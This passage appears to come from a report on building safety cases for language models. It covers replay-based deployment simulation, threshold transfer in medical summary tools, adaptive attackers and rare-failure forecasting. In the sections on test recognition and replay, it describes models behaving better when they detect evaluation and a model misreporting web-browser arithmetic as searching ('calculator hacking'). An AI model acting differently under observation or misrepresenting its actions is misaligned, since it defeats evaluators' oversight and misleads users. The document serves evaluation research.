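Williams and colleagues measured the difference more usefully, by comparing rates of misbehaviour. They had three GPT-5-series models each answer the final turn of 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the results with what happened in ChatGPT after release. The WildChat estimates of these rates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. That makes WildChat useful to outside auditors, who have no access to private logs. However, the average error cannot be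 used as the limit on mismatch in a coverage bound, because some categories had larger errors.

Another approach is to build a benchmark from real business requirements, as *AlphaEval* (2026) does with 94 tasks from seven companies. *AlphaEval* keeps the ambiguous instructions that most benchmarks remove, which makes the tasks more realistic. The best system scored 64.41 on average. For a claim about a new company, however, the exchangeable unit is the company. Even if the seven companies were a random sample, they could support a guarantee of at most 7/8, or 87.5%.

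### Hard items and changing models

Benchmark builders often keep the items that models get wrong, because easy items don't distinguish one model from another. Suppose a model fails half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the rest, so it fails on 1% of traffic. If the developer collects prompts on which it failed and runs it on them again, it fails on 50%, which looks like an improvement although the model is unchanged. A new model that fails half the time on a different 2% of prompts would get a perfect score on the collection and still fail on 1% of traffic.

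Something like this may explain the weak results for Challenging Prompts. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of disallowed content whose frequency in ChatGPT changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for a random sample of ordinary conversations. With nine categories and three releases, there were at most 27 changes to predict, so both percentages are rough.

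Replacing the model also changes the scores. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that flags likely errors in medical summaries written by a language model. One of its guarantees is that, on average, at most 15% of summaries contain an invented statement that the tool has not flagged. To meet this limit on summaries of doctor–patient conversations, the tool flagged 13.7% of sentences when Llama-3.3-70B wrote them and 62.0% when GPT-5 did. Bedi and colleagues recalibrated the tool for each model and warn against reading their results as evidence that thresholds carry over.

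Users also change over time. In the ChatGPT data, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and its successor. Some of that variation may come from updates OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions during the same weeks.

### Attackers who see the defence first

An attacker chooses the next input after learning what the defence blocks, so attacks after release are not exchangeable with those in the calibration set. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of the attack prompts used to calibrate it. An attacker who tries 100 different prompts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. The attacker can then publish that prompt, and if most other attackers copy it, most attacks will succeed even though the filter is unchanged.

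For this kind of testing, Kaur recommends counting a whole campaign as one case. An expert who sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply has run one trial, and an independent repeat needs a fresh start with no shared information. A failed campaign is good evidence of safety only if the same campaign would have succeeded against an unsafe model. If the campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one, failure is nine times as probable when the model is safe. If the figures are 90% and 85%, failure is only 1.5 times as probable.

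Developers can measure the first of these rates by running the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous capability, but Kaur finds that almost none report it. Even a well-measured campaign shows only how hard a model is to break. To turn that into a miss rate, a developer would also need to know how many people will try and how skilled they are.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the shuttle's forecaster, which works the same way on a test track as on the street, a language model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave better than it would with real users. In a safety case this acts as a conditional shift, because the same request leads to a different outcome. Strictly speaking, the model must be responding to some difference in its input, such as an exam-like format, but an audit of topics and languages would not cover it.

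Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own earlier work and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the records in every group of traditional evaluations and 5.38% of real conversations. Suppose a model misbehaves on 0.1% of requests when it thinks it is in a test and on 2% otherwise. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, testing would show a misbehaviour rate of about 0.12%, while the rate in real use would be about 1.9%.

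That example probably overstates the present effect, because a model that can recognise a test when asked will not necessarily think about it unprompted. The possibility of being in an alignment test came up in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of test runs, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

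Anthropic decided not to publish full results for one set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, and that its internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

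Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Apollo therefore concluded, as quoted in Transformer, that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

More test cases of the same kind do not help, and reweighting helps little when the model recognises nearly all of them. More realistic tests may help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that after the UK's AI Security Institute changed the software that runs its simulated scenarios, models described the tests as evaluations about as often as they did real deployment data. But a model may still behave differently in tests even if it describes them no differently from deployment, so a safety case would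 also need to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in service.

### Thresholds that transferred between medical data sets

Developers sometimes defend a borrowed calibration set by showing that its threshold worked elsewhere. Bedi and colleagues provide an unusually clear test of this defence. Their tool flags invented statements in a summary and shows a clinician source sentences that look important and seem to be missing from it. They calibrated the tool so that, with 95% confidence, it misses at most 15% of each document's true omissions on average.

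Thresholds set on each of five data sets were applied unchanged to the other four. In 19 of the 20 transfers, the tool failed to show at most 15% of omissions. In the other, from one hospital system's discharge summaries to another collection of hospital notes, it failed to show 15.5%.

The guarantee did not cover any of these transfers. Most succeeded because the thresholds had slack. The method chooses cautious thresholds to give 95% confidence, and these thresholds missed only 2.1% to 10.3% of omissions on their own data sets. For the thresholds chosen on radiology reports, the miss rate rose fivefold, from 2.1% on those reports to 11.1% on scientific articles, and stayed within the limit only because it started so low.

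The control on invented statements had a smaller margin for error. On one set of discharge summaries, it missed at least one invented statement in 12.7% of documents when calibration and test documents came from a random split. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated on the shorter documents and tested on the longer ones, the figure rose to 17.5%. The hospital system and document type were the same in both tests, but longer summaries offer more opportunities for error.

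A safety case could include slack to allow for mismatch. The developer would need to choose the amount of slack beforehand and give evidence that the mismatch in service will not exceed it. Twenty transfers among five data sets cover only the mismatches between those data sets, and data from another hospital may differ more.

### Replaying real conversations

A provider that already has users can draw its test cases from them. Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation:

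1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything in each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind, and use its rate in the replies as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations and compare.

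Replayed conversations contain ordinary requests in the proportions in which people made them, including kinds that nobody thought to list. They also look much like real use to the model, and all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in production.

Across 60 forecasts for three models and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual ones. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Those forecasts did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. But replay gave the better forecast for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

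The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. A safety case that multiplied the forecast by five to allow for error would have stated a limit of 8.5, less than a quarter of the actual rate.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. Using conversations that users had held with an older model contributed less to the errors. With a perfect replay environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This result is encouraging for a claim about ordinary chat, but it comes from successive models in one series, and a major new ability could change what people ask for.

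Agents are harder to replay because they edit files and send requests to other systems, and letting an unreleased model actually do this could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses. When the second model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool calls, a third model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

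This part of the study used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a simulation of internal coding traffic. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks and that GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many high-severity warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's employees are a reasonable population for a claim about the company's internal use, but outside customers may set very different tasks.

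### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A million replayed conversations have less than a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a small sample. A model's replies vary, so a prompt that has produced only safe replies may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call a prompt's probability of producing a harmful reply its elicitation probability, p. They estimate it by sampling many replies or calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

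The forecast relies on a linear pattern among the riskiest prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to the score −ln(−ln p) and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of each score's rarity. They then extend the line to predict the highest scores in a much larger set of prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. In a deployment with 100,000 prompts, the worst prompt would have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, far higher than any in the small sample.

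In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes tested, the forecasting method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a large error for a coverage bound, but forecasts this accurate may be enough to show a developer that a failure will probably appear at scale.

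A language model wrote the prompts, and Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets from the same source. They assume that test and deployment prompts have the same distribution, and they did not study attackers who adapt. The method therefore addresses the difference in size between a test and a deployment, which falls under Kaur's first condition. If users later find a new way of asking that works half the time, results from the old prompts will not reveal it.

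### Consent, labels and delay

Sampling real conversations raises a greater privacy problem than sampling street encounters, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and identifiable information, and used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data. Anthropic's Clio system uses a language model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so analysts can see which uses are common without reading individual chats. These groups can supply an operational profile, but calibrating a threshold also requires a score and a true outcome for each case.

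A provider that respects consent can sample only the conversations of people who allow the use of their data. Suppose these make up 60% of all conversations and have a miss rate of 1%. Without any evidence about the other 40%, the overall miss rate could be as high as 40.6%. The provider could narrow this range by comparing the two groups on features it may lawfully count, such as language and length. It could also ask a random sample of the others for permission, though those who agree may still differ from those who refuse.

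Labelling is laborious because most conversations contain nothing of interest. An engineer needs at least 99 examples of calculator hacking to calibrate a monitor that misses at most 1% of it. Calculator hacking occurs in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, so finding 99 examples takes about 281,000 replies. That is too many for people to read, so Williams and colleagues had a model grade them. If a grader wrongly flags one innocent reply in 1,000, it produces about 100 false examples per 100,000 replies, almost three times the number of real ones. Comparing forecasts with production does not reveal these errors, because the same grader measures both.

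Human labellers can disagree too. When Bedi and colleagues applied their thresholds to a few documents that clinicians had labelled, the tool missed 6.7% of omissions in doctor–patient conversations by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by another's. The two clinicians disagreed about which omissions were important. Both figures are imprecise with only about 15 documents, but a safety case would still have to specify whose judgement defines a miss.

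Delay is another problem. OpenAI's study covers four model releases in about eight months, so a provider that spends two months labelling conversations may finish as the next model arrives. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations available. The provider can check real traffic only after release, when it depends on monitors that need time to raise an alarm.

### Claims for a narrow product

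A hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge notes avoids many of these problems. It can fix the model version and the instructions, and the software can reject any other type of document. The users are identifiable staff with little reason to attack the system. Because the hospital holds every document, it can draw a random sample each month and have clinicians label it under its own privacy rules. The calibration cases are real notes in their usual format, so the model has few cues to distinguish testing from normal use.

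The length result suggests one more condition for the ODD. If the calibration set contains no notes longer than 400 sentences, the tool should send longer notes to a clinician to summarize by hand.

The sample can be small if the limit is loose. Bedi and colleagues need at least 19 documents to support a 15% limit on missed omissions with 95% confidence, and larger samples reduce the number of sentences that clinicians have to check. The hospital would need 299 randomly chosen summaries with no dangerous errors to show, with the same confidence, that at most 1% of summaries contain one. That is manageable if it produces 2,000 summaries a month. The result covers that month, and the hospital would repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the format of its notes.

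A product with a valid bound may still not be useful. On long discharge records, Bedi and colleagues' tool had to show clinicians 65.7% of the source sentences to keep missed omissions within the limit. A hospital might decide that reading two-thirds of the record saves too little time.

The provider of a general assistant can make a similar claim about part of its traffic. For example, it can claim that a named version of the model misbehaved in a specified way on at most a stated fraction of messages sent in March by users who share their data, as judged by a named grader. It can extend the claim to later months by adding an allowance for change. It has much less basis for claims about business customers whose conversations it does not sample, tools it has not yet released, or attackers who will study the finished product. For those cases, it can report the results of attack campaigns and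 leave out the coverage bound.
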